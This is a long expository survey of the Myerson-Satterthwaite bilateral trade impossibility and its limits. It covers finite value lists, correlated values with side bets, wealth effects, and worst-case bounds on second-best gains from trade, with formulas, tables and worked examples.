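Othman and Sandholm wanted to know how common the feasible cases are. They used a computer to take two lists of values, with their probabilities, and search for payments that satisfied every constraint under the efficient rule. All the constraints are linear in the payments, so a linear program either finds such payments or shows that none exist.

They first drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities for the example with values 1 or 3 and 0 or 2, and reported that efficient trade was feasible in about 85% of them. The condition $\beta + y \ge 3\beta y$ gives 82%, and the sample is too large for chance to explain the difference. Both percentages understate the economic importance of the impossibility. The infeasible 18% of cases contain about 32% of the total gains from trade, because efficient trade fails where worthwhile sales are most likely.

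Othman and Sandholm then considered longer lists, with the buyer's and seller's values alternating between 0 and 1. Their "arbitrary" priors assign each value a random probability. Their other priors come from rounding values drawn from two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two curves have independent random means, the same random mean, or means that add up to 1. The table gives the share of 5,000 random priors for which efficient trade was feasible.

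| Values per side | Arbitrary | Independent normal | Identical normal | Opposite normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 87.4% | 100% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 58.0% | 80.1% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31.7% | 14.1% | 33.7% |

With arbitrary priors, efficient trade is almost never possible once each side has ten possible values. With independent normal priors, it is still possible in nearly a third of cases, but Othman and Sandholm note that many of these leave little room for trade. If the buyer's value is usually low and the seller's usually high, few traders can demand rents.

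Othman and Sandholm also rounded uniform values, moving the buyer's down and the seller's up to the nearest value on the list. Efficient trade was feasible with up to four values on each side and infeasible with five or more. Under other distributions it can fail with fewer, such as three equally likely values on each side, where the buyer's are 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and the seller's are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Othman and Sandholm's rounding makes the highest-value buyer and the lowest-value seller half as likely as the other types, which lowers the rents.

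When efficient trade was infeasible, Othman and Sandholm calculated the smallest average subsidy that would make it possible, and described the amounts as relatively small. With 20 values on each side, the subsidy averaged 0.134 for arbitrary priors, 0.150 for independent normal priors, 0.089 for identical normal priors and 0.203 for opposite normal priors. These amounts are small compared with the range of values, which is 1, but not compared with the gains from trade. For the rounded uniform priors, the path formulas give the following figures, which agree with theirs to within 0.001 for the lists they studied.

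| Values per side | First-best gains | Smallest subsidy | Subsidy as a share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.018 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.079 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 97% |
| Continuous range | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |

One of their findings conflicts with the theory. In up to about 4% of the priors in a batch, the program found an efficient mechanism only if the organizer destroyed some of the buyer's money. This should never be necessary, because a rule that balances the budget on average can also balance it for every pair of reports. The formula $P_B(b) + P_S(s) - \mathbb{E}[P_S(s)]$ can give negative payments, which the program ruled out, but a product avoids them. Once the seller has received any average surplus as a lump sum, $P_B(b)$ and $P_S(s)$ have the same mean, $M$, and the buyer can pay the seller

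$$t(s,b) = \frac{P_B(b)\,P_S(s)}{M}.$$

Averaging over either trader's values leaves the other's expected payment unchanged, and no payment is negative. Numerical error may explain these cases, which are too few to affect the main pattern.

### What holds for every finite list

*On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms* (Matsuo, 1989) and a 2009 paper by Nenad Kos and Mihai Manea proved that the impossibility does not generally hold when traders have finitely many possible values.

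Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2016), in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for finite lists that is analogous to the 1983 one. They also showed that, for any two lists, every value can be given a positive probability in a way that makes efficient trade feasible. When values are continuous and their ranges overlap, no positive densities make it feasible.

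We can find such probabilities by taking the worthwhile sale with the smallest gain, say from a seller with value $s^*$ to a buyer with value $b^*$, and giving these two values almost all the probability. No other value on either list lies between them, because it would allow a worthwhile sale with a smaller gain. A seller with value $s^*$ who claims the next higher value is therefore claiming at least $b^*$, and almost no buyer would pay more than that. Similarly, a buyer with value $b^*$ who claims a lower value has almost no chance of buying. These traders therefore need almost no rent, and the gain of $b^* - s^*$ covers it. In the example with buyer values 1 or 3 and seller values 0 or 2, the sale from 0 to 1 is one of those with the smallest gain. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ and $y = 0.95$ gives $\beta + y = 1$, far above $3\beta y \approx 0.14$.

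Flesch and colleagues also studied mechanisms in which no trader ever regrets the outcome. For rules based on trading thresholds, this requirement allows only the outcomes that posted prices can achieve, much as Hagerty and Rogerson had found. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013) considered a special class of mechanisms that never leave a trader worse off in an earlier working paper, *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*. If all the values on each list are equally likely, such a mechanism can be efficient only when the lists are short.

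### One formula for all priors

The 1983 condition divides by densities, and the conditions for lists use sums. Some priors need both, such as one under which a buyer has a 30% chance of valuing the object at exactly 1 and otherwise has a value spread over a range. Liu and colleagues give a single condition for any independent priors on $[0,1]$. The two monotonicity conditions stay as they were in 1983. A rule that meets them is implementable with Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim participation and budget balance (expected or pointwise) exactly when $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$, where now

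$$\Lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_b\!\left[b\,x_B(b) - \int_0^b x_B(t)\,dt\right] - \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[s\,x_S(s) + \int_s^1 x_S(t)\,dt\right].$$

The first bracket is the most that a buyer with value $b$ can be made to pay on average, and the second is the least that a seller with value $s$ must receive.

Liu and colleagues' proof follows the 1983 proof up to the point where the rents are written as integrals of $x_B$ and $x_S$. The argument up to there does not use a trader's own prior, which matters only when averaging over that trader's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite then rewrote the average rent as a correction to each value, which required a density. Liu and colleagues leave the rent as an integral, so they do not need one.

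When values come from a list, the integrals still run over values that no trader can have, so the rule must specify a chance of trade for those values too. In the 1983 example, with the range extended to run from 0 to 4, there are two natural ways to do this:

| Treatment of values off the lists | Buyer with value 3 pays | Seller with value 1 receives | $\Lambda(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trade stays at zero across the gaps | 3/2 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
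| Efficient trade at every value | 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

Each of these traders occurs half the time and the others never trade, so $\Lambda(x)$ is half the difference between the two amounts. In the first row, a buyer with value 2 would never get the object, so a buyer with value 3 gains nothing by claiming a value of 2. In the second row, a buyer with value 2 would get the object whenever the seller's value was 1, so a buyer with value 3 must receive a rent to report truthfully. Nobody has a value of 2, so both rules produce the same sales between the traders who exist. The designer can therefore choose the first rule, and efficient trade is feasible.

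### Does a finite list refute the theorem?

Othman and Sandholm questioned the theorem's relevance because its proof relies on continuous ranges and no computer can represent every real number. Their own results weaken this objection. For uniform priors, 100 values on each side already bring the smallest subsidy to 97% of the gains, and a computer can represent far more values than that. Efficient trade becomes possible when the overlap between the two ranges has wide gaps, which rounding to the nearest cent does not create.

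The designer must also be certain that no values fall in the gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite remark that in their example, adding any positive density, however small, across both ranges makes efficiency impossible again. Suppose that with probability 1% the seller's value is uniform between 1 and 4 instead of being 1 or 4, and that with probability 1% the buyer's is uniform between 0 and 3. By the formula for arbitrary priors, the efficient rule's budget surplus drops from $+0.5$ to about $-0.497$, so efficient trade would need a subsidy equal to the entire gains from trade. The surplus drops because the rule must now let the occasional buyer with value 2 trade, and every buyer with value 3 can pose as one.

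But a fixed price of 2 still needs no subsidy and secures 99.7% of the first-best gains, because the sales it misses are rare. So whether exact efficiency is possible can depend on details of the priors that hardly affect how much the traders can gain.

Results for finite lists can also carry over to continuous ranges. Liu and colleagues round sellers' values up and buyers' values down to a grid, and show that applying any implementable grid rule to the rounded values gives an implementable rule for the original values. The budget surplus is unchanged and the gains are at least as large. As the grid becomes finer, the first-best gains on the grid approach those under the original priors. Liu and colleagues therefore need to study only finite lists to find what share of the first-best gains the second best always secures.

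A rule that is efficient on a grid is not efficient when applied to continuous values by rounding them. When uniform values are rounded to four points on each side, efficient trade leaves a budget surplus of $1/343$. Applied to values that are uniform on $[0,1]$, the same rule leaves the same surplus but achieves only about 80% of the first-best gains, compared with 84% under the second-best rule. For example, a seller with value 0.2 and a buyer with value 0.5 should trade, but the rule prevents the sale because it rounds the seller's value up to $3/7$ and the buyer's down to $2/7$.

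Finite lists are consistent with the 1983 theorem, which assumes positive densities, but they show that the theorem needs this assumption. Overlapping ranges and private information are not enough to make efficient trade impossible. The budget condition, by contrast, applies to every prior.

### Gaps made by withholding information

Gaps can also arise because the traders know only roughly what the object is worth to them. Suppose both values are uniform on $[0,1]$, but the buyer learns only whether their value is above $1/3$, and the seller only whether theirs is below $2/3$. A risk-neutral trader acts on the expected value, which is $1/6$ or $2/3$ for the buyer and $1/3$ or $5/6$ for the seller. These are the values of the 1983 example, divided by 6 and with $1/6$ then added, so the efficient price of 2 becomes $1/2$.

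Schottmüller shows that a price of $1/2$ then yields gains of

$$\frac23 \times \frac23 \times \left(\frac23 - \frac13\right) = \frac{4}{27} \approx 0.148,$$

or 88.9% of the first best. Fully informed traders cannot get more than 84.4% under any mechanism that meets the constraints, and would get only 75% at this price. A buyer with value 0.4 would refuse to pay $1/2$ if they knew their value, but a buyer who knows only that it is above $1/3$ accepts. Some of the resulting sales are harmful, as when that buyer purchases from a seller with value 0.6. The additional worthwhile sales more than make up for them.

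The best information structure for this purpose always divides the range of values into intervals, and each trader learns only which interval their own value is in. In the uniform example, Schottmüller's numerical search reached 97.5% of the first best with four intervals on each side, and more intervals did not help. Using this method requires someone who can control what both traders learn before they trade. A seller who already knows what the object is worth to them is in the position the 1983 theorem describes.

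## Correlated values and other preferences, 1991 to 2026

The 1983 budget condition applies whether the traders' possible values form a list or a continuous range, but it assumes that the traders' values are independent and that each trader's payoff is linear in money. Economists have dropped each assumption in turn and found cases in which efficient trade becomes possible even though the ranges of values overlap.

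### A bet on the other trader's value

The 1983 proof relies on buyers with different values expecting the same payment when they make the same report. This fails when values are correlated, and so does the rent formula derived from it. An organizer can then recover the rents by using bets on the seller's report.

Suppose again that the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's is 0 or 2. Out of every 40 pairs of traders, the numbers with each combination of values are:

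| | Seller's value 0 | Seller's value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Buyer's value 3 | 21 | 9 |

A buyer with value 3 thinks the seller's value is 0 with probability 70%, while a buyer with value 1 thinks this has probability 90%. The first-best gains from trade are 2.025. If the buyer's and seller's values were independent, with each value as likely as it is here, efficient trade would need a subsidy of about 0.19.

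Suppose an organizer sells at a price of 1 to buyers who report 1. A buyer with value 3 who claimed a value of 1 would get the object 70% of the time and gain 2 each time, or 1.40 on average. To remove this temptation, the organizer adds a bet to the report of 1. The buyer receives 0.70 if the seller reports 0 and pays 6.30 if the seller reports 2. The bet is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.70 - 0.1 \times 6.30 = 0 \quad \text{(value 1)}, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.70 - 0.3 \times 6.30 = -1.40 \quad \text{(value 3)}.$$

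It costs the honest buyer nothing on average and removes any gain the other buyer could get from lying, so the organizer can charge a buyer who reports 3 the full price of 3.

The same bet works for the seller because the table is symmetrical. A seller who reports 2 sells at 2, receives 0.70 if the buyer reports 3, and pays 6.30 if the buyer reports 1. The organizer can buy at a price of 0 from a seller who reports 0. The organizer therefore collects all the gains from trade, 2.025 on average, and can return them to the traders in equal lump sums of about 1.01. Every worthwhile sale takes place, everyone expects to gain, and the organizer breaks even on average.

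### From lists to continuous values

Myerson gave the first example of such a scheme in 1981, for an auction. Extending his example, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a general theorem for auctions with finitely many possible values. Thomas Gresik studied trade between one buyer and one seller in *Efficient bilateral trade with statistically dependent beliefs* (1991). In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992), McAfee and Reny extended the method to continuous values and gave conditions under which two traders can bargain efficiently.

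Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, set out McAfee and Reny's mechanism step by step. The seller receives the buyer's reported value whenever a sale takes place, as in Vickrey's scheme, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the seller. A buyer who reports $r$ always pays a fee $A(r)$ and, if there is a sale, also pays $r$ minus a discount $D(r)$. Let $H(r \mid b)$ be the probability that a buyer with value $b$ assigns to the seller's value being at most $r$. The buyer's expected payoff is

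$$u(b,r) = [\,b - r + D(r)\,]\,H(r \mid b) - A(r).$$

The designer chooses $A$ and $D$ so that, for each report $r$, this payoff is zero for a buyer whose value really is $r$ and no higher for anyone else. Setting both $u$ and its slope in $b$ to zero at $b = r$ gives

$$D(r) = \frac{H(r \mid r)}{-\,\partial H(r \mid b)/\partial b\,\big|_{b=r}}, \qquad A(r) = D(r)\,H(r \mid r).$$

This works if two conditions hold. First, buyers with higher values expect sellers to have higher values too, so $H(r \mid b)$ falls as $b$ rises. A buyer who understates their value then has a smaller chance of earning the discount than the buyer they imitate. Second, $b + H(r \mid b)\,/\,[\partial H(r \mid b)/\partial b]$ never decreases in $b$, which is a condition on how fast $H$ falls. This second condition ensures that the payoff is highest when $b = r$.

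Satterthwaite and colleagues use an example in which each value is the sum of a common component, about which nobody knows anything in advance, and an independent draw from a standard bell curve. For one buyer and one seller, their formulas give a discount of 1.77 and a fee of 0.89. An honest buyer has an equal chance of a sale or no sale. If there is a sale, the buyer gains 0.89 and the organizer loses 0.89. If there is none, the buyer loses 0.89 and the organizer makes 0.89. The expected gains from trade are only 0.56, and they all go to the seller.

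Kosmopoulou (2001), in *Dependence in Private Values and Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient mechanisms can also divide the gains in other ways. This matters if the organizer wants to avoid losses after the fact, which are inevitable when one trader gets all the gains. In the bell-curve example, however, giving the buyer all 0.56 would still leave a loss of 0.32 when there is no sale.

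### Without a banker

In both examples the organizer breaks even only on average. When traders' values are independent, a payment formula lets them do without a banker, but that formula fails when their values are correlated.

In the example with 40 pairs, both traders pay 6.30 when the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 2. If they dealt directly, whatever one lost the other would win. Let $t(s,b)$ be the buyer's payment to the seller. A buyer with value 1 and a seller with value 2 take part willingly only if

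$$9\,[1 - t(0,1)] - t(2,1) \ge 0, \qquad 9\,[t(2,3) - 2] + t(2,1) \ge 0.$$

Adding the two conditions removes $t(2,1)$ and shows that $t(2,3)$ must exceed $t(0,1)$ by at least 1. Adding the honesty conditions for a buyer with value 3 and a seller with value 0 shows that the difference can be at most 0.9. No payments satisfy both requirements, so efficient trade is impossible here without a banker.

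Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, show when groups of any size can do without an outside party to balance the budget. They assume finitely many types and give two conditions on the joint distribution of types.

The first condition, from Crémer and McLean, is that the beliefs a participant of one type holds about the other participants must not equal a weighted average of the beliefs that participant would hold as other types. This makes it possible to design a bet that is fair for an honest participant and unfavourable for one who lies.

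The second condition, which Kosenok and Severinov call Identifiability, concerns who should receive the money that liars lose. If the seller collects the buyer's losses, the seller may misreport to make an honest buyer look like a liar. Identifiability requires that, whenever the reports follow a distribution other than the true one, at least one participant has a report for which the others' reports follow a pattern that this participant could not have produced by lying alone. The organizer can safely give the money to a participant who makes such a report.

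If both conditions hold, every rule with nonnegative expected gains is implementable with voluntary participation and pointwise budget balance, and the participants can divide the gains in any way. If either condition fails, the efficient rule is not implementable for some preferences.

With two traders the conditions can never both hold. Suppose the buyer ignores their own value and picks a report at random, choosing each value as often as it occurs among buyers. The two traders' reports then look independent. They would look exactly the same if the buyer were honest and the seller picked at random, so nobody could tell which of them had lied. Identifiability therefore fails whenever the values are correlated. If they are independent, all of a trader's types have the same beliefs, and Crémer and McLean's condition fails. (Kosenok and Severinov state that Identifiability fails for two people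 with equal numbers of types and conjecture the same for unequal numbers.)

The same argument explains a remark by d'Aspremont and colleagues that two people cannot use balanced bets to give each other a strict incentive for honesty. Each person would have to lose by reporting at random instead of honestly. But the reports have the same distribution whichever person reports at random, and they cannot both lose because one person's loss is the other's gain.

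Efficient trade is still possible for some pairs of correlated values. In the example with values 1 or 3 and 0 or 2, suppose the combinations $(s,b) = (0,1)$ and $(2,3)$ are equally likely. Efficient trade without a banker is then possible exactly when $(0,3)$ is at most twice as likely as either of them. Prices of 1 at $(0,1)$, 2 at $(2,3)$ and 1.5 at $(0,3)$ are enough to achieve it without bets.

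Both conditions hold much more often with three or more participants than with two. They hold for almost every joint distribution if no participant has more types than there are combinations of the others' types and, when there are exactly three participants, at least one has three or more types. When three participants have two types each, Identifiability holds for 88% of randomly drawn distributions.

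Kosenok and Severinov give an example with two buyers and two sellers who cannot trade efficiently when their values are independent. If the probability of the combination of values most favourable to trade is raised, and that of the least favourable is lowered by the same amount, efficient trade with a balanced budget becomes possible, however small the change.

### What the bets require

A result that depends on an arbitrarily small change in probabilities should arouse suspicion, and the size of the bets shows why. In the example with 40 pairs, let $q_1$ and $q_3$ be the probabilities that buyers with values 1 and 3 assign to the seller's value being 0. The amount a buyer who reports 1 must risk is

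$$\frac{2\,q_1 q_3}{q_1 - q_3}.$$

This amount is 6.30 when the beliefs are 90% and 70%, and about 56 when they are 76% and 74%, although the object is worth at most 3. The traders must have the money and must not mind the risk. Even with the lump sum of 1.01, an honest buyer with value 1 has a 10% chance of losing 5.29.

The designer must know the traders' beliefs precisely. If a buyer with value 3 thought the seller's value was 0 with probability 75% instead of 70%, the bet would no longer deter a lie, and the buyer would gain 0.45 by claiming a value of 1. In 1987 Robert Wilson criticized mechanism design for relying on rules like this, which depend on beliefs nobody can observe.

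The organizer would have to leave a rent of 1.80 to any buyers with value 3 who had the same beliefs as buyers with value 1. Kosenok and Severinov assume there are no such buyers. They consider this reasonable in cases such as bidding for mineral rights, where a firm's survey of the ground affects both its expected profit and its beliefs about its rivals.

Satterthwaite and colleagues asked whether the bets are worth using in larger markets. They extended McAfee and Reny's mechanism to $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers and compared it with a simple double auction, in which everyone names a price and a single market price determines who trades. Sellers have no reason to misstate their values, but buyers bid slightly below theirs.

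| Buyers and sellers per side | First-best gains | Share lost in the double auction | Loss of a buyer who does not trade, with bets | Largest possible deficit, with bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 7.9% | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 1.6% | 0.40 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 6.08 | 0.26% | 0.32 | 7.98 |
| 16 | 12.46 | 0.06% | 0.27 | 16.20 |

With eight traders on each side, the bets recover about a quarter of one percent of the gains from trade, but they cause half the buyers to lose money and require the organizer to hold a reserve larger than the total gains. The bets compare less badly with simple procedures when there is only one trader on each side, because simple procedures then lose much more of the gains.

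Large groups may not need large bets. Kosenok and Severinov cite work by McLean and Andrew Postlewaite showing that small payments are enough when the other participants' reports reveal almost everything one person knows about the state of the world. No one then has much to gain by lying, but the result requires someone to cover any deficit.

### The right to walk away

All these mechanisms require a trader who loses a bet to pay. Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, assume instead that either side can veto the outcome once the terms are known and take its outside option. They study two parties who divide a sum of known size, each with a private outside option. A sale fits this description if the seller's outside option is $s$ and the buyer's is the sum minus $b$. Compte and Jehiel prove that without a subsidy, some inefficiency is inevitable under every form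 of correlation, as long as private information is dispersed.

In the example with 40 pairs, the bets stop working because a buyer who reports 1 and learns that the seller has reported 2 would walk away rather than pay 6.30. An honest buyer with value 1 would refuse to pay more than 1 for the object, so a buyer with value 3 who claims a value of 1 gains at least 2 whenever the seller's value is 0, or 1.40 on average. This buyer must receive at least that much for being honest, and so must a seller with value 0. Three quarters of buyers and of sellers are of these types, so the rents average at least 2.10, which exceeds the average gains from trade of 2.025. Efficient trade is now impossible even with a banker who covers deficits in some cases and breaks even on average.

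A veto is also stronger than a guarantee that honest traders never lose, because traders who have lied can use it too. Signing a contract early may not remove the veto. Compte and Jehiel's *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* gives the example of labour contracts, most of which let employees leave whenever they want.

Traders may also believe in a correlation that does not exist. *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* considers traders who overestimate how similar others' tastes are to their own. In a double auction, these sellers ask for less and these buyers offer more than fully rational traders would, so more of the worthwhile sales go through, though some still fail.

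### When wealth affects what people will pay

The other assumption is that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever else they have. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that richer people are willing to pay more for the object.

In their simplest example, a trader with money $m$ has utility $m$ without the object and $(1+\theta)m$ with it, where $\theta$ is the trader's private type, between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller starts with 1 and the buyer with 3. They put the object and all their money into a pot, and a lottery awards everything to the seller with probability $1/4$ and to the buyer with probability $3/4$. A seller of type $s$ expects

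$$\tfrac14 \times 4(1+s) = 1+s,$$

the same as from staying out. A buyer of type $b$ expects $3(1+b)$, compared with 3 from staying out. Nobody reports anything, so there is nothing to lie about, and no outsider pays.

The lottery is efficient in the sense that no other arrangement would make one trader better off without hurting the other. Money is worth more to whoever has the object, so it is efficient for one trader to hold both. If $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, an outright sale at 0.10 would give the seller the same utility as the lottery. The buyer would get $1.9 \times 2.9 = 5.51$ from the sale, but expects 5.70 from the lottery.

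When a dollar is worth more to one trader than to the other, the 1983 proof fails at a later step than it does with correlated values. The buyer's payoff still rises with their type, as honesty requires. But the proof then adds up the payoffs of the buyer, the seller and the outsider, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so the payments cancel and leave the average of $b - s$ over the sales. Without that assumption, payments can create gains, and these can cover the rents.

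Garratt and Pycia's main theorem assumes that utility is strictly concave in money and that a trader's type affects the value of the object proportionally more than the value of money. Efficient trade is then possible with Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim participation and a balanced budget for every initial division of money except one, provided that utility varies little enough with private information or the range of possible types is narrow enough. The theorem holds for any distribution of types, correlated or not, and no trader risks more money than they have.

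The proof has three cases, two of which are easy. If the seller is rich enough, the seller should keep the object, and if the seller is poor enough, a fixed price works. In the intermediate case, efficiency requires a lottery. Efficiency determines how much money each trader has in each outcome but not the probability of getting the object, so the designer can adjust that probability to make honesty optimal. In the 1983 model, efficiency instead determines who gets the object and leaves only the payments open.

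Honesty is usually optimal only on average over the other trader's possible types. Garratt and Pycia show that if efficiency requires a lottery and each trader keeps some money in both outcomes, then for almost all utility functions no efficient mechanism makes honesty optimal for traders who know each other's types.

### Close to the linear case

The theorem may seem to contradict the 1983 result, since it allows preferences as close to linear as one likes. But the closer they are, the narrower the range of types for which it works. Suppose a trader's utility is $V(m)$, plus their type if they get the object. If the traders have total money $M$ and the seller ends up with $m$, Garratt and Pycia's conditions for an efficient lottery reduce to

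$$\frac{s}{b} = \frac{V'(m)}{V'(M-m)}.$$

Suppose a dollar is worth at most 2% more to someone with none of the traders' money than to someone with all of it. The right-hand side then lies between $1/1.02$ and 1.02, so a lottery in which both traders keep some money is efficient only if their types are within 2% of each other. If both types are uniform on $[0,1]$, about one pair in fifty meets this condition. For the other pairs, efficiency requires that the object go to whoever values it more, unless one trader ends up with no money. As $V'$ approaches a constant, the pairs for which such a lottery is efficient shrink to those with equal types, and the rents of the 1983 model return.

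With stronger wealth effects, the range of types can be wide. Garratt and Pycia give an example with $V(m) = \log m$ and both types uniform between 2 and 100. The seller ends up with the share $b/(s+b)$ of the money whether or not they keep the object. A seller who reports a higher type therefore gets less money but is more likely to keep the object. Everyone gains by taking part, but the seller starts with less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the traders' money. The example proves that efficient trade is possible with very uncertain values, but it does not represent ordinary sales.

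Risk aversion can also make simpler procedures more efficient. Garratt and Pycia cite Chatterjee and Samuelson's finding that double auctions approach full efficiency as traders become infinitely risk averse. In a 2023 version of their paper, Garratt and Pycia report that two parties with substantial private information can trade efficiently under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion and the elasticity of trade.

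## How much of the gains must be lost, 2008 to 2026

When values are independent and payoffs are linear in money, the best rule that needs no subsidy usually has to give up some worthwhile sales. In the uniform example, these sales account for 16% of the first-best gains. From 2008 onwards, economists and computer scientists tried to find out how large the loss can be under any pair of independent priors. Liu and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by showing that the second best is always at least half of the first best, and that for some priors it is barely more than half.

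### A price between the medians

McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, published in 2008, that if the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's, posting any price between the two medians achieves at least half of the first-best gains.

The proof is short. At a price $p$, the gain from a sale splits into the buyer's part, $b-p$, and the seller's part, $p-s$. Averaging each part gives

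$$\mathrm{GFT}(p) = F_S(p)\int_p^\infty (1-F_B(t))\,dt + (1-F_B(p))\int_0^p F_S(t)\,dt.$$

The first-best gains are the integral of $F_S(t)(1-F_B(t))$ over all $t$. This product never exceeds either factor, so the two integrals above add up to at least the first best. The posted price therefore achieves a share of the first best at least as large as the smaller of $F_S(p)$ and $1-F_B(p)$. When $p$ lies between the medians, both probabilities are at least one half.

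McAfee considered the condition reasonable for many markets. Without it, posted prices can fail almost completely. Suppose that values lie between 0 and some large number $T$, that the buyer's value exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, and that the seller's value is at most $t$ with probability $e^{-(T-t)}$. (The small remaining probabilities fall on $b=T$ and $s=0$.) Most buyers then have values near 0 and most sellers have values near $T$. The first-best gains are

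$$\int_0^T e^{-(T-t)}\,e^{-t}\,dt = T e^{-T},$$

but a price $p$ yields only $e^{-T}(2 - e^{-p} - e^{-(T-p)})$, which is less than $2e^{-T}$. With $T=20$, no posted price secures even a tenth of the first best, and the share tends to zero as $T$ grows. The worthwhile sales are spread evenly over the whole range, and their gains average only about 1, so few of them straddle any one price.

The second-best rule does much better in this exponential example. The virtual values are $b-1$ and $s+1$, so a sale changes the budget surplus by $b-s-2$. If the rule allows only sales with a gain of at least $k$, the average gain is $k+1$, and the budget balances at $k=1$. A fraction $1/e$ of the worthwhile sales meet this threshold, and their average gain is twice the overall average. For large $T$, the second best is therefore $2/e$ of the first best, or about 73.6%. Liad Blumrosen and Yehonatan Mizrahi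 proved in 2016 that no general guarantee can exceed this figure.

### A coin decides who makes the offer

Any guarantee proved for a simpler mechanism that meets the same constraints also holds for the second best. Most work before 2026 used the random-offerer mechanism, in which a coin toss selects the seller or the buyer to name a price, and the other accepts or refuses. Neither has to trade at a loss, and no outsider pays.

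In the uniform example, a seller with value $s$ who wins the toss chooses the price that maximizes $(p-s)(1-p)$, which is $(1+s)/2$. The buyer accepts if $b$ is at least this high, and the expected gains are

$$\int_{(1+s)/2}^1 (b-s)\,db = \tfrac38(1-s)^2,$$

which averages $1/8$ over the seller's values. A buyer who wins the toss offers $b/2$, and the expected gains are again $1/8$. The mechanism thus secures 75% of the first best, the same as the best posted price. In the exponential example, the seller asks for $s+1$ and the buyer offers $b-1$. Whoever wins the toss, they trade when $b-s\ge 1$, which is the second-best rule.

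In 2017, Johannes Brustle, Yang Cai, Fa Wu and Mingfei Zhao showed that the random-offerer mechanism always secures at least half of the second best. Writing $\phi_B$ and $\phi_S$ for the two virtual values, any implementable rule $x$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{GFT}(x) \ \le\ \mathrm{GFT}(x)+\Lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[x(s,b)\,\{b-\phi_S(s)\}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[x(s,b)\,\{\phi_B(b)-s\}\big].$$

The first term on the right is at most the expected profit of a buyer who always makes the offer, and the second is at most the expected profit of a seller who always does. Each profit is part of the total gains from trade when that trader makes the offer, so the two profits sum to at most twice the gains under the random-offerer mechanism.

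A guarantee relative to the first best took longer. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) reports that Yuan Deng and three co-authors had just proved the first one, a share of $1/8.23$, or 12%, in a paper that appeared in 2022. Fei's *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade* (2022) raised the share to $1/3.15$, or 31.8%, and Hartline and Wang's *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) later gave a geometric proof. Jo's *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) raised the share very slightly, to $1/\pi$. Bei, Wu and Zhou's *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) then raised it to $1/e$, or 36.8%.

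Bei, Wu and Zhou rank buyers from the highest value to the lowest and sellers from the lowest to the highest, with ranks between 0 and 1. If a sale is worthwhile at one pair of ranks, it is also worthwhile at every pair where neither rank is worse. They shrink this region of worthwhile sales by multiplying the buyers' ranks by $e^{-h}$ and the sellers' by $e^{-(1-h)}$, where $h$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, so the area shrinks by a factor of $e$ for every $h$. The boundary of the smaller region sets an asking price for each seller and an offer price for each buyer. If the seller proposes the price with probability $1-h$ and the buyer with probability $h$, the proposer's profit averages exactly $1/e$ of the first-best gains. Proposers who choose their own prices earn at least as much.

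This argument uses only the profit of the trader who makes the offer. In the exponential example, that profit is exactly $1/e$ of the first best, so no argument of this kind can prove a larger share. The other trader gains the same amount, so the mechanism achieves $2/e$ of the first best in this example.

Babaioff and colleagues refuted the natural conjecture that the random-offerer mechanism always secures half of the first best by finding priors under which it secures less than 49.5%. In 2026, Cai, Vineet Gupta, Zun Li and Aranyak Mehta used an AI-guided evolutionary search to find priors that give 48.2%, and Jo found others that give 46.0%. Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, reduced the figure to 43.7% by nesting smaller and smaller copies of a seller's distribution inside one another. The mechanism's exact worst case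 for two traders therefore lies between 36.8% and 43.7%.

### How the proof of one half works

The examples where the random-offerer mechanism does badly put no limit on the second best, because a different rule might do better in them. Before Liu and colleagues studied the second-best rule directly, its worst-case share of the gains was known only to lie between 31.8% and 73.6%.

Rounding the values to a grid reduces the problem to finite lists. Liu and colleagues then put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of budget surplus. By linear programming duality,

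$$\text{second best} = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_x\ \left[\mathrm{GFT}(x)+\lambda\Lambda(x)\right],$$

where $x$ ranges over the rules that satisfy the two monotonicity conditions. It is therefore enough to find, for each $\lambda$, a rule that makes the bracket at least half of the first best. The rule can be different for each $\lambda$, and it may even run a deficit.

If the seller's partly corrected values do not increase with the true values, Liu and colleagues replace the seller's prior with one under which they do. The replacement leaves the maximum of the bracket unchanged and never lowers the first best, so it cannot make the inequality easier to satisfy.

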